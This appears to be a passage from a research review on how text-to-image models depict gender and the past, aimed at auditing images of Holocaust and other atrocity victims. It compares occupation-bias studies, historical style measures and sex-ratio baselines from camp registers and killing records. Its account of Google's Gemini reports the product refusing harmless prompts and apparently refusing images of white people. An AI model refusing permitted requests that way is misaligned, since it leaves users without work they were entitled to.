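| Published September 2026 (*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*) | DALL-E 3 | Politics, by language and country | Under 17% to 72% of prompts |
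| Published September 2026 (*IMPLICIT-Bench*) | Nano Banana 2 | Stereotypes | 21.2% of requests |
| Published September 2026 (*IMPLICIT-Bench*) | GPT Image 2 | Stereotypes | 0.3% of requests |

These rates don't all measure the same thing. *IMPLICIT-Bench* counts every failed request, whereas the study of prompt revision counted a DALL-E 3 prompt as refused only after 25 failed attempts. Suppose the product blocked 90% of attempts at some prompt, each independently. All 25 attempts would fail only about 7% of the time (0.9 to the power of 25), so the prompt would usually count as accepted. Yet a user who tried it once would have a 90% chance of getting no image. An audit should report how many times it tried each prompt and how many attempts failed.

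### What remains uncounted

The collection *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) includes an essay by Richardson-Walden on AI-generated images of the Holocaust. The essay is theoretical, with no list of prompts and no figures, so it does not supply the missing count. Richardson-Walden argues that a film director chooses and arranges images to convey a message about the past, while Midjourney rearranges visual signs according to probabilities, detached from the cultures that gave them meaning. She calls the results "post-representational".

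Even if Richardson-Walden is right, counting the men and women in generated images still makes sense. She accepts that the training data are full of cultural meaning and that viewers interpret generated pictures much as they interpret others. A user shown ten male prisoners therefore sees only men, however the pictures were made. Her argument is a better objection to asking what the model "meant" by showing men.

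In the same collection, the historian Jana Keck writes that diffusion models repeatedly turn women into implausibly young girls who are white, slim, conventionally attractive and often subtly sexualised. She gives no numbers, and the study she cites in support tested software that classifies the gender of real faces, not image generators. Her observation could still be correct, and an audit that recorded only the share of women would miss the pattern she describes.

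Related studies have examined either text about atrocities or images that don't show historical victims. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) used 74 prompts in English, Ukrainian and Russian to test the written answers of early versions of Bing Chat, Google Bard and ChatGPT. The prompts concerned Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, including crimes against Jews, Poles and Ukrainians. This mix of victim groups would also suit an image audit, because results for Jewish victims alone can't show whether a model depicts other victims differently.

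Makhortykh and Bareikytė list the demographics of the people in the images as a subject for future research. Makhortykh writes in Politik & Kultur that groups led by Richardson-Walden, Todd Presner and Tobias Ebbrecht-Hartmann are "increasingly looking into" AI-generated distortion of the Holocaust, so a demographic count may appear soon.

### From Ukraine to the Holocaust

The war studies are not enough to predict that models will avoid atrocity context when asked for Holocaust victims, because a picture without blood can still show an atrocity. A row of healthy-looking prisoners behind a fence, for example, counts as atrocity context. The two measures differ widely in the Facebook posts, with striped uniforms in 81% and dead or badly injured prisoners in 11%. A model could show no corpses and still place as many faces in atrocity context as Makhortykh and colleagues found on Google (75.7%).

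The available photographs also differ. News sites covering the war in Ukraine rarely show the dead, so a model trained on their pictures has little gore to reproduce. The familiar photographs of the Holocaust come largely from the camps, and many of those taken at liberation show corpses. If models simply follow their training data, their images of the war in Ukraine should be much less graphic than their images of the Holocaust.

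Safety filters could change the result in either direction. A filter that blocks only corpses would remove the most graphic camp scenes but leave the standing prisoners, so the share of images with atrocity context might hardly change. A filter that rejects anything recognisable as a camp might leave mostly portraits and memorials. Midjourney blocked every Holocaust prompt in late 2023 but answered every prompt about Ukrainian cities in March 2024. The model versions and prompt wordings differed, but a company can clearly filter one atrocity more strictly than another.

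The war pictures are an even poorer guide to how models depict the gender of victims. Two thirds of those with people show soldiers, and most soldiers in Ukraine are men, so one would expect mostly men. The prompt "Holocaust victim" doesn't specify a soldier, and could produce either a male prisoner, like those who dominate Google's results, or a mother and child, like those in the 1945 newspapers. The democ. team's pictures of a "German concentration camp" don't show which is more likely, because most of the people in them have no visible faces.

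## How do image models depict gender and the past?

Two lines of research come closer to the missing count of depicted victims than the tests of camp and war pictures do. One compares generated pictures of people at work with Google's image results for the same jobs, and the other measures how models depict ordinary people in past centuries and decades.

### Generated workers and Google's

Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Smiling Women Pitching Down*, used DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model from 2022, to make 15,300 pictures of people in 153 occupations, and compared them with 2021 census figures on the workforce and with Google Images. DALL-E 2 showed too few women in occupations where most workers are men, and too many where most are women. The women in its pictures also smiled more often than the men and more often had their heads pitched downwards, particularly in female-dominated occupations. Both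 kinds of bias were stronger in the generated pictures than in the Google Images results.

A second comparison covered more occupations and two more generators. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) prompted DALL-E 2, Midjourney and a version of Stable Diffusion with "A portrait of" followed by each of 1,016 US occupations, which gave about 8,000 pictures. They then searched Google for the same words and kept the first ten images for each occupation.

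| Source | Share of women |
|---|---|
| US workforce | 46.8% |
| Google Images | 44.5% |
| DALL-E 2 | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion | 35% |
| Midjourney | 23% |

The workforce figure is a poor comparison for the others because it weights occupations by their number of workers, while the image figures weight them roughly equally. Google's figure is weighted the same way as the models', so it is the fairer standard. Midjourney's figure is more than 20 percentage points below Google's, while DALL-E 2's is only 2.5 points below.

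DALL-E 2's small shortfall is compatible with the exaggeration that Sun and colleagues found, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose women make up 20% of Google's images for one job and 80% for another, but 5% and 95% of a model's images. The average is 50% for both Google and the model. Pooling prompts about prisoners with prompts about families could hide a similar exaggeration in an audit of victims.

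Zhou and colleagues suggest that web images may not be the source of the models' gender bias, since the gender balance in Google's results was close to that of the workforce. This goes too far, because the first ten results are the pictures Google ranks highest and may differ a good deal from those the models learned from.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with Google for newer models. Several studies have compared newer models with labour statistics or with each other, and they show no steady improvement.

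In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, using five prompt wordings and 20 seeds for each occupation to produce 2,000 pictures per model. On average, women make up about half the US workforce in these occupations, but they were 23% of the people shown by the two oldest models, 19% for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and 30% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Nearly half of US scientists are women, but between 82% and 99% of the generated scientists were men.

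The low point at SDXL may partly result from the image size used in the test. Gupta and Brown made every picture 512 pixels wide, half the width Stability AI designed SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 for, and SDXL tends to produce worse pictures at that size. It is unknown whether the smaller size also changes the share of women.

Gupta and Brown also conclude that prompt wording affects newer models more than older ones. They measure this by the standard deviation of the share of men across the five wordings, which rose from 9.6 points in the oldest model to 13.3 in the newest. But each share comes from only 20 pictures. Even if wording has no effect, chance produces a standard deviation of about 11 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20)) for a model that shows women half the time, and about 4 points for one that shows men 97% of the time. Reusing the same seeds for every wording may reduce these figures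 somewhat. The measure therefore tends to rise when a model becomes more balanced, as the newest one did. Other studies confirm that wording matters, but this is weak evidence that its effect has grown.

Midjourney also still depicts workers mostly as men. For *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a collection of generated pictures, researchers prompted Midjourney for 67 occupations without specifying gender, once by job name and once by describing the role. It showed a man in 73.9% of the 134 pictures, including 82.1% of those prompted by job name and 65.7% of those prompted by description.

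Results for OpenAI's models are mixed. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that DALL-E nearly always showed more women than men, almost the opposite of Stable Diffusion. The researchers noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts before generating the pictures, which could explain the result. Gupta and Brown tested GPT-image-1, a later OpenAI model, on five of their occupations. Their table adds up to 70 men in 100 pictures, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. (Their text gives 68.5%, which is impossible if each of the 100 pictures counts as either a man or a woman.) None of these studies tested Google's Nano Banana models or OpenAI's latest ones.

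### When the prompt says only "person"

Occupations bring their own stereotypes, so some researchers have left them out of their prompts. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, asked DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and SDXL for a "color portrait photograph of a person" in March and April 2025. Women appeared in 73.4% of the 192 pictures, although the researchers had expected mostly men. Adding "warm" to the prompt barely changed that share, but adding "competent" reduced it to 23.4%. SDXL produced 56 women in 64 pictures of a "person" and none in 64 pictures of a "competent person".

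They suggest that companies may have overcorrected earlier biases, and mention OpenAI's published efforts to correct them. But DALL-E 3 was the only generator to show women and men about equally often for "person", so the overall majority of women came from the other two. An earlier version of Stable Diffusion also favoured women. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), researchers generated 50 pictures of a "person" with each of two models. Stable Diffusion showed women in 66% of its pictures, while DALL-E 2 showed men in 70%.

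The word "portrait" could explain the 2025 result more simply, since the filter behind LAION-Aesthetics favoured portraits of young women. However, Zhou and colleagues also asked for portraits and got mostly men when the prompt named a job, so the word can't have a strong effect in every prompt.

### Two ways to get the shares wrong

A model could show men unless something in the prompt suggests a woman, or it could exaggerate the imbalances in its training pictures. Either tendency would produce mostly male firefighters, but only the first would produce mostly male hairdressers. Sun and colleagues found that both male and female majorities were exaggerated. But in Gupta and Brown's test, 57.6% of the pictures for ten traditionally female occupations showed men. Men made up 69% of the hair stylists SDXL generated, although 92% of hair stylists in the US are women.

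The largest study, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), found signs of both. It used 3,217 prompts that began with "a person" or a similar phrase and added an activity, place, object or occupation. Five open-weight models each made 200 pictures per prompt. The researchers removed pictures without a person of recognisable gender and pictures that showed both women and men, which left about 2.3 million of 3.2 million.

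The models mostly showed men. They showed mostly women for subjects stereotypically linked to women, such as baby care (88% women) and nursing jobs (96%). Images of places had a higher share of men than images of activities. Women outnumbered men in only a few groups of places, such as schools and childcare settings, and made up around 10% or less in those related to transport and industry.

Girrbach and colleagues could demonstrate exaggeration only for occupations, because no statistics exist on the gender of people who stand in car parks or rake leaves, but they suspect it happens elsewhere too. They also cite evidence that some apparent exaggeration results from how researchers write their prompts. For example, if people caption pictures of women "female mechanic" but pictures of men just "mechanic", the word "mechanic" on its own appears mostly with pictures of men. A model prompted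 with "mechanic" may then show a smaller share of women than the training pictures of mechanics do, even though it has correctly learned how captions relate to pictures.

Captions of photographs from the camps may also specify gender more often for women than for men. An archive would naturally caption a picture from Ravensbrück "women prisoners" and one from Mauthausen "prisoners". If that is common, a model trained on equal numbers of photographs of men and women would still produce mostly men for the prompt "prisoner". An auditor could check by counting how often captions in a public training set specify each gender.

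### Smiles and tilted heads

Image models still show women smiling more often than men. In pictures of people at work, *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found that 66.7% of women and 27.6% of men generated by DALL-E 3 were smiling. The shares were 74.5% and 33.3% for Ideogram, another commercial generator.

Weinmann and colleagues also planned to count smiles, but smiling varied too little within each generator for this to be useful. When they asked for portraits of a "man" or a "woman", everybody in DALL-E 3's pictures smiled, as did 97% of the people in SDXL's, while only two of Midjourney's 256 portraits showed a smile. They measured the curve of the lips instead and found that women smiled more broadly than men. Women's faces also took up less of the picture than men's in DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and women tilted their heads sideways more than men in DALL-E 3 and slightly more in SDXL.

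Weinmann and colleagues interpret smiles and tilted heads as signs of low dominance, a reading that suits studio portraits. In a picture of a camp, a lowered head could just as well show grief or exhaustion, so an audit that recorded head position in atrocity pictures would need to interpret it differently.

### Thirty thousand pictures of the past

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, tested how models depict the past. They filled in the prompt "A person [activity] in the [time period]" with 100 activities and ten periods. The activities include listening to music, cooking dinner, praying and carrying belongings during a journey. The periods are the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st and five decades of the 20th (the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s). Three open-weight models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, each generated ten images per prompt.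 The resulting dataset, HistVis, has 30,000 images.

HistVis covers activities that people have always done and leaves out historical events and famous people, so that differences between periods would come from the model and not from the activity. This makes the periods easy to compare, but it means that HistVis contains no wars or atrocities. The 1940s are also missing.

The first measure concerns style. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić trained a classifier on pictures from WikiArt, an online art collection, to recognise drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs. They relabelled photographs with very little colour as monochrome. The visual style dominance score of a model m for a period t is the share of the most common style:

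VSD(m, t) = max over styles s of P_m(s | t)

Here P_m(s | t) is the proportion of the model's pictures for that period that are in style s. A score of 1 would mean that every picture had the same style.

| Period | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | 0.88 painting | 0.86 painting | 0.93 engraving |
| 1910s | 0.75 monochrome | 0.82 monochrome | 0.73 monochrome |
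| 1930s | 0.77 monochrome | 0.79 monochrome | 0.73 monochrome |
| 1950s | 0.50 monochrome | 0.54 monochrome | 0.66 monochrome |
| 1970s | 0.91 photograph | 0.85 photograph | 0.33 photograph |
| 21st century | 0.84 photograph | 0.94 photograph | 0.83 illustration |

For FLUX.1 in the 1950s and SDXL in the 1970s, the lead over the second most common style is within the margin of error.

Although no prompt mentioned a style, naming the 1910s or 1930s was enough to make about three quarters of the pictures black and white. These scores measure part of what Roland Meyer calls "pastness", but they can't show whether a picture resembles a documentary photograph or a film still.

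The researchers also tried to remove the effect in SDXL by asking for "a photorealistic image" and telling the model to avoid black and white. SDXL then produced fewer monochrome pictures, but paintings and illustrations replaced them rather than colour photographs. For the 1930s, the most common style changed from monochrome (73%) to painting (51%). Some of these "paintings" may be misclassified photographs. The researchers measured the classifier's accuracy on WikiArt pictures, and a very smooth generated photograph could resemble a painting.

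It is debatable whether showing the 1930s in black and white is a bias. Most surviving photographs from the decade are black and white, so a model that imitates them matches the photographic record, though not what people saw. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić accept that such styles are not factual errors, but object that they reinforce fixed ideas of how a period is supposed to look.

### Headphones in the 18th century

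The second measure detects anachronisms, objects that don't belong in the period. For each prompt, the language model GPT-4o listed objects that might wrongly appear and wrote a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether a listener in the 18th century is using headphones. Three models that can interpret pictures (GPT-4o, LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL) answered the questions for every picture, and the majority answer was used.

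Stable Diffusion 3 made the most errors. The method flagged about 15% of its pictures of the 17th and 18th centuries and 25% of those of the 1930s, compared with 12–13% of FLUX.1's pictures across the centuries and fewer than 7% of SDXL's in any period. Examples include a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. These objects tended to appear when the prompt described an activity associated with them, so a prompt about communicating with a device could produce a smartphone whatever the century.

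De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested the method by asking people to look for anachronisms in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3. The majority vote agreed with the software 75% of the time. The researchers call this well above chance, but the right baseline depends on how often people found anachronisms. If they found them about as often as the software did, in 10–25% of the pictures, a program that always answered "no" would agree with them at least 75% of the time. The pictures clearly contain anachronisms such as headphones and laptops, but exactly how often is uncertain.

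The three models differed mainly on clothing and backgrounds. Those are the details that matter most in a picture of a camp, where the likely errors are a wrong badge or the gate of a different camp. A method that relies on a language model to list possible errors would need a historian to write or check the list.

### Who appears in the past

For the third measure, the researchers used FairFace, a program that labels perceived gender and race. They discarded labels with a confidence below 0.7, which excluded 4% of the pictures, often because the faces were blurred. A second program gave the same gender label as FairFace for 95.9% of a sample of 5,000 pictures.

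The models differed widely. SDXL's 17th century had about 70 women to 930 men, whereas Stable Diffusion 3's 1950s had about 700 women to 300 men. In the test by Gupta and Brown, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had shown 70% men in pictures of occupations. SDXL appears in three of these studies, and its results range even more widely:

| Prompt given to SDXL | Share of women | Study |
|---|---|---|
| "color portrait photograph of a person" | 87.5% | Weinmann and colleagues |
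| "color portrait photograph of a competent person" | 0% | Weinmann and colleagues |
| 20 occupations in five wordings | 19% | Gupta and Brown |
| "A person [activity] in the 17th century" | 7% | De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić |

The studies used different settings and labelling methods, but these differences could hardly explain a range from 0% to 87.5%. SDXL's gender skew varies by subject, so an auditor cannot measure it once and apply the result to every subject.

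To decide which shares were wrong, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić needed an expected share for each activity and period. Since no statistics cover all of them, they asked GPT-4o to estimate a plausible breakdown by gender and race. They then calculated two gaps for each group:

- Under-representation = expected share − observed share, if the observed share is lower, and otherwise 0.
- Over-representation = observed share − expected share, if the observed share is higher, and otherwise 0.

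If GPT-4o's expected share of women for a prompt is 65% and the pictures show 40%, women are under-represented by 25 percentage points and men over-represented by 25. The researchers averaged these gaps over the prompts in each of 20 categories. For FLUX.1's pictures of cooking and dining, women's average under-representation was 19.34 points and their average over-representation was 5.34. Both are above zero because the share of women was below the expected share for some prompts and above it for others. The difference between the two averages is 14 points, which is how far the share of women fell below the expected share on average.

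Cooking is an exception, however. The paper states that FLUX.1 tends to over-represent men, but in its table men are under-represented on balance in 16 of the 20 categories, including art, where the shortfall is 43.57 points. The table's labels are probably correct, because they fit the paper's examples (too many men cooking, too many women in education). If so, FLUX.1's images of the past usually showed more women than GPT-4o predicted.

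### Why a language model's estimate is weak evidence

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked GPT-4o's estimates against figures from Our World in Data, a public collection of statistics, and the gender estimates were off by an average of only 1.9 points. But the check covered just three categories (education, agriculture and work) and nothing before the 19th century. The figures are also freely available online, so GPT-4o may have learned them in training. If so, its estimates could still be poor where no statistics exist, such as on who drank from bottles in the 18th century.

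Language models and image models are also trained on overlapping material. If books and websites exaggerate how rarely women painted, GPT-4o may underestimate the number of women painters and an image model may generate too few. The gap between them would then be small even though both were wrong. A large gap doesn't show which model is wrong. The researchers repeated the analysis with LLaMA-3.2 and got nearly the same gaps, but two language models trained on similar text can share an error.

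Another problem is that the prompts name no country. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić told GPT-4o to consider the whole world, and by that standard FLUX.1 over-represented white people in agriculture by about 58 points. The gap would be much smaller compared with European farms, and an English prompt doesn't settle which standard is right.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić acknowledge most of these limitations. They describe their estimates as a coarse approximation for finding extreme cases, not a substitute for historical records. An auditor can often get better estimates for victims of a particular atrocity, because historians have studied who was deported, imprisoned and killed.

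### From ordinary people to victims

None of these studies used a prompt about victims, so applying their results to victims is a matter of inference.

The safest prediction is that prompts about the Holocaust would produce mostly black-and-white pictures, at least from models like those in HistVis. Monochrome was the most common style in those models' pictures of the decades on either side of the 1940s, and in late 2023 two generators made black-and-white pictures of camps without being prompted to. Newer products may differ, especially if they rewrite users' prompts.

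Gender is much harder to predict. Several findings point towards men. The models mostly show men by default and put few women in industrial and transport settings, and captions may mention gender mainly when the prisoners are women. If the models treat barracks and railway platforms like other such settings, a prompt that names a camp should produce mostly men. But "victim" might suggest weakness or a need for care, which the models could associate with women. The word "portrait" might have a similar effect. The models could therefore show a higher share of men among prisoners, and of women among grieving parents, than the photographs do.

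Large differences between prompts are therefore easier to predict than whether a model would show a higher or lower share of women than Google's results, where women made up 40% of adult faces. An auditor who tried only "Holocaust victim" could reach a conclusion about the share of women that "Holocaust prisoner" or "person deported in 1942" would reverse.

The labelling would also be less reliable than in these studies. HistVis lost only 4% of its pictures to unclear faces, because most of its prompts describe one person doing something. A set like the camp pictures from 2023, in which most inmates are faceless, would lose far more.

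## What should the share of women be compared with?

Whether 40% women is too few depends on the baseline an auditor compares it with. That baseline could be an equal split, the sex ratio of the people killed, the ratio in surviving photographs, the ratio in current search results or the practice of memorial museums. These baselines differ by a few percentage points for some atrocities and by almost fifty for others.

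### Prisoners and people who never became prisoners

The sex ratio of the dead is the natural standard for a picture meant to show history. For HistVis, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had to ask a language model for the expected shares, but historians and courts have counted the victims of many atrocities. The count for the Holocaust is incomplete. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust and Nazi Persecution*, no master list of the dead exists, and the totals are estimates based on wartime reports and post-war studies of population loss. Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of the share of women among all six million Jewish victims.

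The most convenient figures come from camp registers. The table in the Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum's *Number of prisoners registered by year* lists 268,500 men and 133,000 women, so women were 33% of registered prisoners. The table is based partly on lists that prisoners secretly copied from camp records. An auditor who used this figure of 33% would conclude that Google shows too many women, because 40% of the adult faces it shows are women's.

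But the registers leave out most of the people who died at Auschwitz. According to the Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum, about 900,000 of the roughly 1.1 million victims were Jews whom the SS murdered in the gas chambers immediately after they arrived, without giving them prisoner numbers. The other 200,000 were registered prisoners, including Poles, Roma and Soviet prisoners of war as well as Jews.

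Sex and age influenced whom the SS registered. In the Yad Vashem podcast episode *Women in Auschwitz*, the historian Na'ama Shik describes how the guards divided each transport into a column of men and older boys and a column of women and children. They sent children under 16 to the gas chambers, along with most people over about 45. Young mothers usually died with their children. The SS also considered women less useful as workers and saw those between 20 and 40 as possible mothers of a new Jewish generation. Shik concludes that the SS sent more women than men to the gas chambers, though she gives no numbers.

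She adds that from mid-1943 the Germans needed labour and admitted more women to the camp. The registers fit her account. Women made up 31% of the people registered in 1942, 37% in 1943 and 41% in 1944–45, so even the share of women among prisoners depends on the year.

The share of women among the dead at Auschwitz depends mostly on the 900,000 people killed on arrival, who were never registered. As a rough calculation, suppose a third of the 200,000 registered prisoners who died were women. Women and girls would then have made up half of all the dead if they were about 54% of those killed on arrival. Shik's description makes that share plausible, but it is not a count.

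### The shootings in Lithuania

German units and their local helpers shot a large part of the victims near their homes, and no camp register covers them. However, some perpetrators kept tallies. Karl Jäger, who commanded Einsatzkommando 3, listed the killings that took place in and around Lithuania between July and November 1941. His list, which Tejeda Barros (2025) analyses in *The Jäger Report*, contains 137,448 victims, 98.5% of them Jewish.

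At first the unit and its Lithuanian helpers killed mainly men. From 4 July to 8 August, the list records 6,190 Jewish men and 487 Jewish women, so women were 7% of the victims. In mid-August the unit began to murder whole communities.

| Place and date in 1941 | Men | Women | Children | Women among the adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panevėžys, 23 August | 1,312 | 4,602 | 1,609 | 78% |
| Zarasai, 26 August | 767 | 1,113 | 687 | 59% |
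| Ukmergė, 5 September | 1,123 | 1,849 | 1,737 | 62% |

The earlier shootings may explain part of the imbalance, because the unit had already killed people in Panevėžys and Ukmergė in the weeks when most of its victims were men.

The share of women among the dead therefore changed greatly within two months, but over the whole period it must have been close to their share of the Jewish population, because hardly anyone survived. Tejeda Barros cites an estimate that the killers murdered about 95% of Lithuania's Jews. If half of the population was female and 5% survived, women and girls made up between 47% of the dead (if all the survivors were female) and 53% (if all were male).

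The same reasoning gives a wider range for women's share of the victims in countries where more Jews survived. The little evidence available suggests that women were more than half of the victims there. The Jewish Women's Archive's *Women in the Holocaust* explains that early in the war many people thought only men were in real danger, so families typically gave men priority for hiding and escape. The best available estimate for the Holocaust as a whole is therefore that about half of the victims, perhaps somewhat more, were women and girls. On Google, women and girls made up roughly 43% of all faces, which is too low by this standard, but not by much.

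### Srebrenica and Ravensbrück

A single baseline would work badly across different atrocities. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured the UN-protected enclave of Srebrenica and killed about 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys. International and Bosnian courts have ruled that this was genocide. *The 2009 Integrated Report on Srebrenica Missing* (Brunborg, Tabeau and Hetland, 2009), an expert report for the prosecution at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, listed 7,692 missing and dead, of whom 68 (0.9%) were women or girls.

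An earlier count, *Accounting for Genocide*, found 48 women and girls among 7,481 people. It also estimated how many victims were missing from the lists, using the overlap between two independent lists. This raised the count by 3.4% for women, which is fewer than two people, and by 0.7% for men. The percentage may be higher for women because some had died along with the husbands who would have reported them. More recent totals are a little higher. The International Commission on Missing Persons' *Srebrenica Figures as of 30 June 2026* (2026) reports 7,023 identified victims but does not divide them by sex.

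If a model matched the share of women on the 2009 list, 400 pictures of people killed at Srebrenica would include three or four women. A sample of 100 pictures would have a 41% chance of including no women, so their absence would not be evidence of bias. A set with 40% women would have about 45 times the share on the list.

Ravensbrück, by contrast, was mainly a women's camp. *The Ravensbrück Women's Concentration Camp*, by the Stiftung Brandenburgische Gedenkstätten, the foundation that runs the memorial, puts the number of prisoners at about 120,000 women and children and 20,000 men. Women and children were therefore about 86% of prisoners, though the share of women was lower because some of the children were boys. A model that showed women in 40% of its pictures would show far too few for "prisoner at Ravensbrück" and slightly too many for "prisoner at Auschwitz".

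The Ravensbrück figure describes everyone deported to the camp, of whom about 28,000 did not survive, while the Srebrenica figure describes the missing and dead. Neither can therefore replace the other kind of baseline. Ravensbrück is also a poor guide to Jewish victims, because only about 20% of its prisoners were Jewish, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Olga Benário Prestes*.

The word "victim" is also ambiguous. At Srebrenica the attackers also drove women and children out of the enclave, and many of the women lost husbands and sons. If "victims of Srebrenica" includes everyone who suffered, 0.9% is much too low for the share of women. An auditor who wants to compare the images with figures for the dead has to prompt the model for people who were killed.

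### An equal split, and what happened to Gemini

Auditors can use an equal split as the baseline for any prompt, without consulting archives. This baseline also addresses the worry that people forget victims they never see. For the Holocaust, it is close to the demographic estimate because the Nazis meant to kill all Jews, although sex often affected when and how they died. *Women During the Holocaust*, a United States Holocaust Memorial Museum text reprinted by My Jewish Learning, explains that the Nazis targeted women because of their supposed race, religion or politics and "not their sex".

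At Srebrenica the killers selected men and boys. A set of pictures with equal numbers of male and female victims would hide that selection, which is one of the most important facts about the massacre. An equal split is a reasonable approximation when perpetrators tried to destroy a whole population, but it is misleading for atrocities like Srebrenica, where they picked out one sex.

Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers in February 2024 show what can happen when a product applies a present-day standard of variety without making this distinction. Users were sharing them about three weeks after Google let the chatbot generate pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) also reported that Gemini appeared to refuse to generate pictures of white people. Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024) reported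 that Google paused the feature on 22 February while critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid earlier failures of image generators. He said that users around the world who asked for football players or someone walking a dog would probably want to see people of more than one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

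Raghavan's explanation is the company's own, and he does not specify how the tuning worked. Still, his distinction is sensible. A request for a dog walker does not specify who the person is, so showing a range of people is reasonable. But historians know the composition of the German army in the 1940s, and a picture of a Black Nazi soldier misrepresents who served a racist regime.

The word "clearly" is a problem because not all of these errors are easy to see. Users noticed the Nazi soldiers because the error was obvious. If a product aimed for equal numbers of women and men, its pictures of people shot at Srebrenica would be just as wrong, but someone who knew little about the massacre might not notice. Pictures of a "Holocaust victim" should show a range of people, including both sexes and all ages, but not the same range as pictures of a "football player". Switching off diversity instructions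 for all historical prompts wouldn't solve this, because the model would then reproduce whatever imbalance it had learned.

An auditor should also check whether a product shows too many women or too few. A product that shows 50% women for both Srebrenica and Ravensbrück probably either applies a gender-balance rule or has learned nothing about either place. One that shows mostly men for both may default to men when depicting prisoners and massacre victims. Testing only the Holocaust, where women made up close to half of the victims, could make a product with a crude balance rule appear to reflect the history.

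Search results are another possible baseline, and Raghavan recommended Google Search for reliable information on sensitive topics. But the Holocaust audit suggests that search results also have a gender imbalance.

### Photographs, search results and museums

Comparing generated pictures with surviving photographs tests whether a model has amplified an imbalance in the photographs or only reproduced it. If the model has only reproduced the imbalance, any complaint about the share of women is about the photographs.

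Nobody appears to have counted the women and men in the surviving photographs of Holocaust victims. To do so, an auditor would have to choose which collections to use and decide whether a picture copied by thousands of websites should count once or once per copy. Counting each picture once would give the share of women in the collections, while counting every copy would come closer to their share in a model's training data.

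The photographs also cover the events unevenly. According to the Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum, the Nazis deported almost 440,000 Jews from Hungary to Auschwitz in May and June 1944. The Auschwitz Album has about one picture for every 2,200 of these deportees, and there are no pictures of most other transports.

One picture in the album shows how differently a photograph and a register can record the same day. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) describes a large group of women and children in heavy coats beside a train, already separated from the men. The SS murdered most of them in the gas chambers, and those victims do not appear in the prisoner statistics. A man in a striped uniform at the edge of the picture, probably a prisoner on a work detail, would be in the statistics. A model could show mostly women if it was trained mainly on pictures like this one, or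 mostly men if it was trained on pictures of barracks, and in both cases its output would be consistent with its sources.

Current search results are the easiest baseline to collect. An auditor can enter the same words in Google and a text-to-image model on the same day and label both sets of pictures the same way. This comparison shows whether someone who switches from searching to generating will see fewer women. It is a weak test of accuracy, because the 40% on Google may include guards and politicians, and a model that matched Google would also reproduce any error in Google's results.

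The main argument for using memorial museums as the comparison is that curators have spent decades thinking about how to show victims. They can correct for what the photographers left out, and they may deliberately give a small group more space than its numbers would justify. *Females Were Youngest and Oldest Victims of Srebrenica* (2018), from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), gives women this kind of space in journalism. It tells the story of Hasima Spiodic, a 22-year-old whose brother could not persuade her to join a convoy of women and children leaving for safety. An exhibition about her and nine male victims could be accurate and still show 10% women, more than ten times their share of the dead.

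That freedom makes it hard to derive a comparison figure from museum practice. Museum visitors can read how exceptional Spiodic's case was, but a single generated picture of a woman comes without that explanation. Makhortykh and colleagues say that no single way of showing Holocaust victims dominates among museums, and that the trends they describe apply mainly to Western Europe and the United States. An auditor would therefore have to name particular museums and count the people in their exhibitions.

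### One set of pictures against five standards

Suppose an auditor asks a model for a "Holocaust victim" 400 times, and every picture shows one adult. Women appear in 160 pictures, or 40%. The result could count as biased against women, biased in their favour or accurate, depending on what it is compared with.

| Baseline | Share of women | Result for a set with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 10 points too low |
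| People killed in the Holocaust | Probably about half | Probably about 10 points too low |
| Prisoners registered at Auschwitz | 33% | 7 points too high |
| Adults shot in Panevėžys, Zarasai and Ukmergė on the three dates above | 70% | 30 points too low |
| Google's results | 40.3% | Accurate |
| Surviving photographs | No count | Unknown |
| Memorial museums | No count | Unknown |

The rows for Auschwitz and Lithuania show the errors that result if an auditor takes the sex ratio of the dead from whichever part of the record is easiest to find. They are not additional standards. The two errors go in opposite directions, and the camp figure is more tempting because it comes from an official table and covers 400,000 people.

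The baselines also have to cover the same age groups. Google's 40.3% covers adults, the estimate of about half covers all ages, and the Ravensbrück figure combines women with children. In a picture of a mother with two young sons, women are a third of the people but all of the adults.

Sample size matters too. With 400 pictures, the auditor can distinguish a 40% share of women from both 33% and 50%, but with 50 pictures, the auditor can't distinguish it from either.

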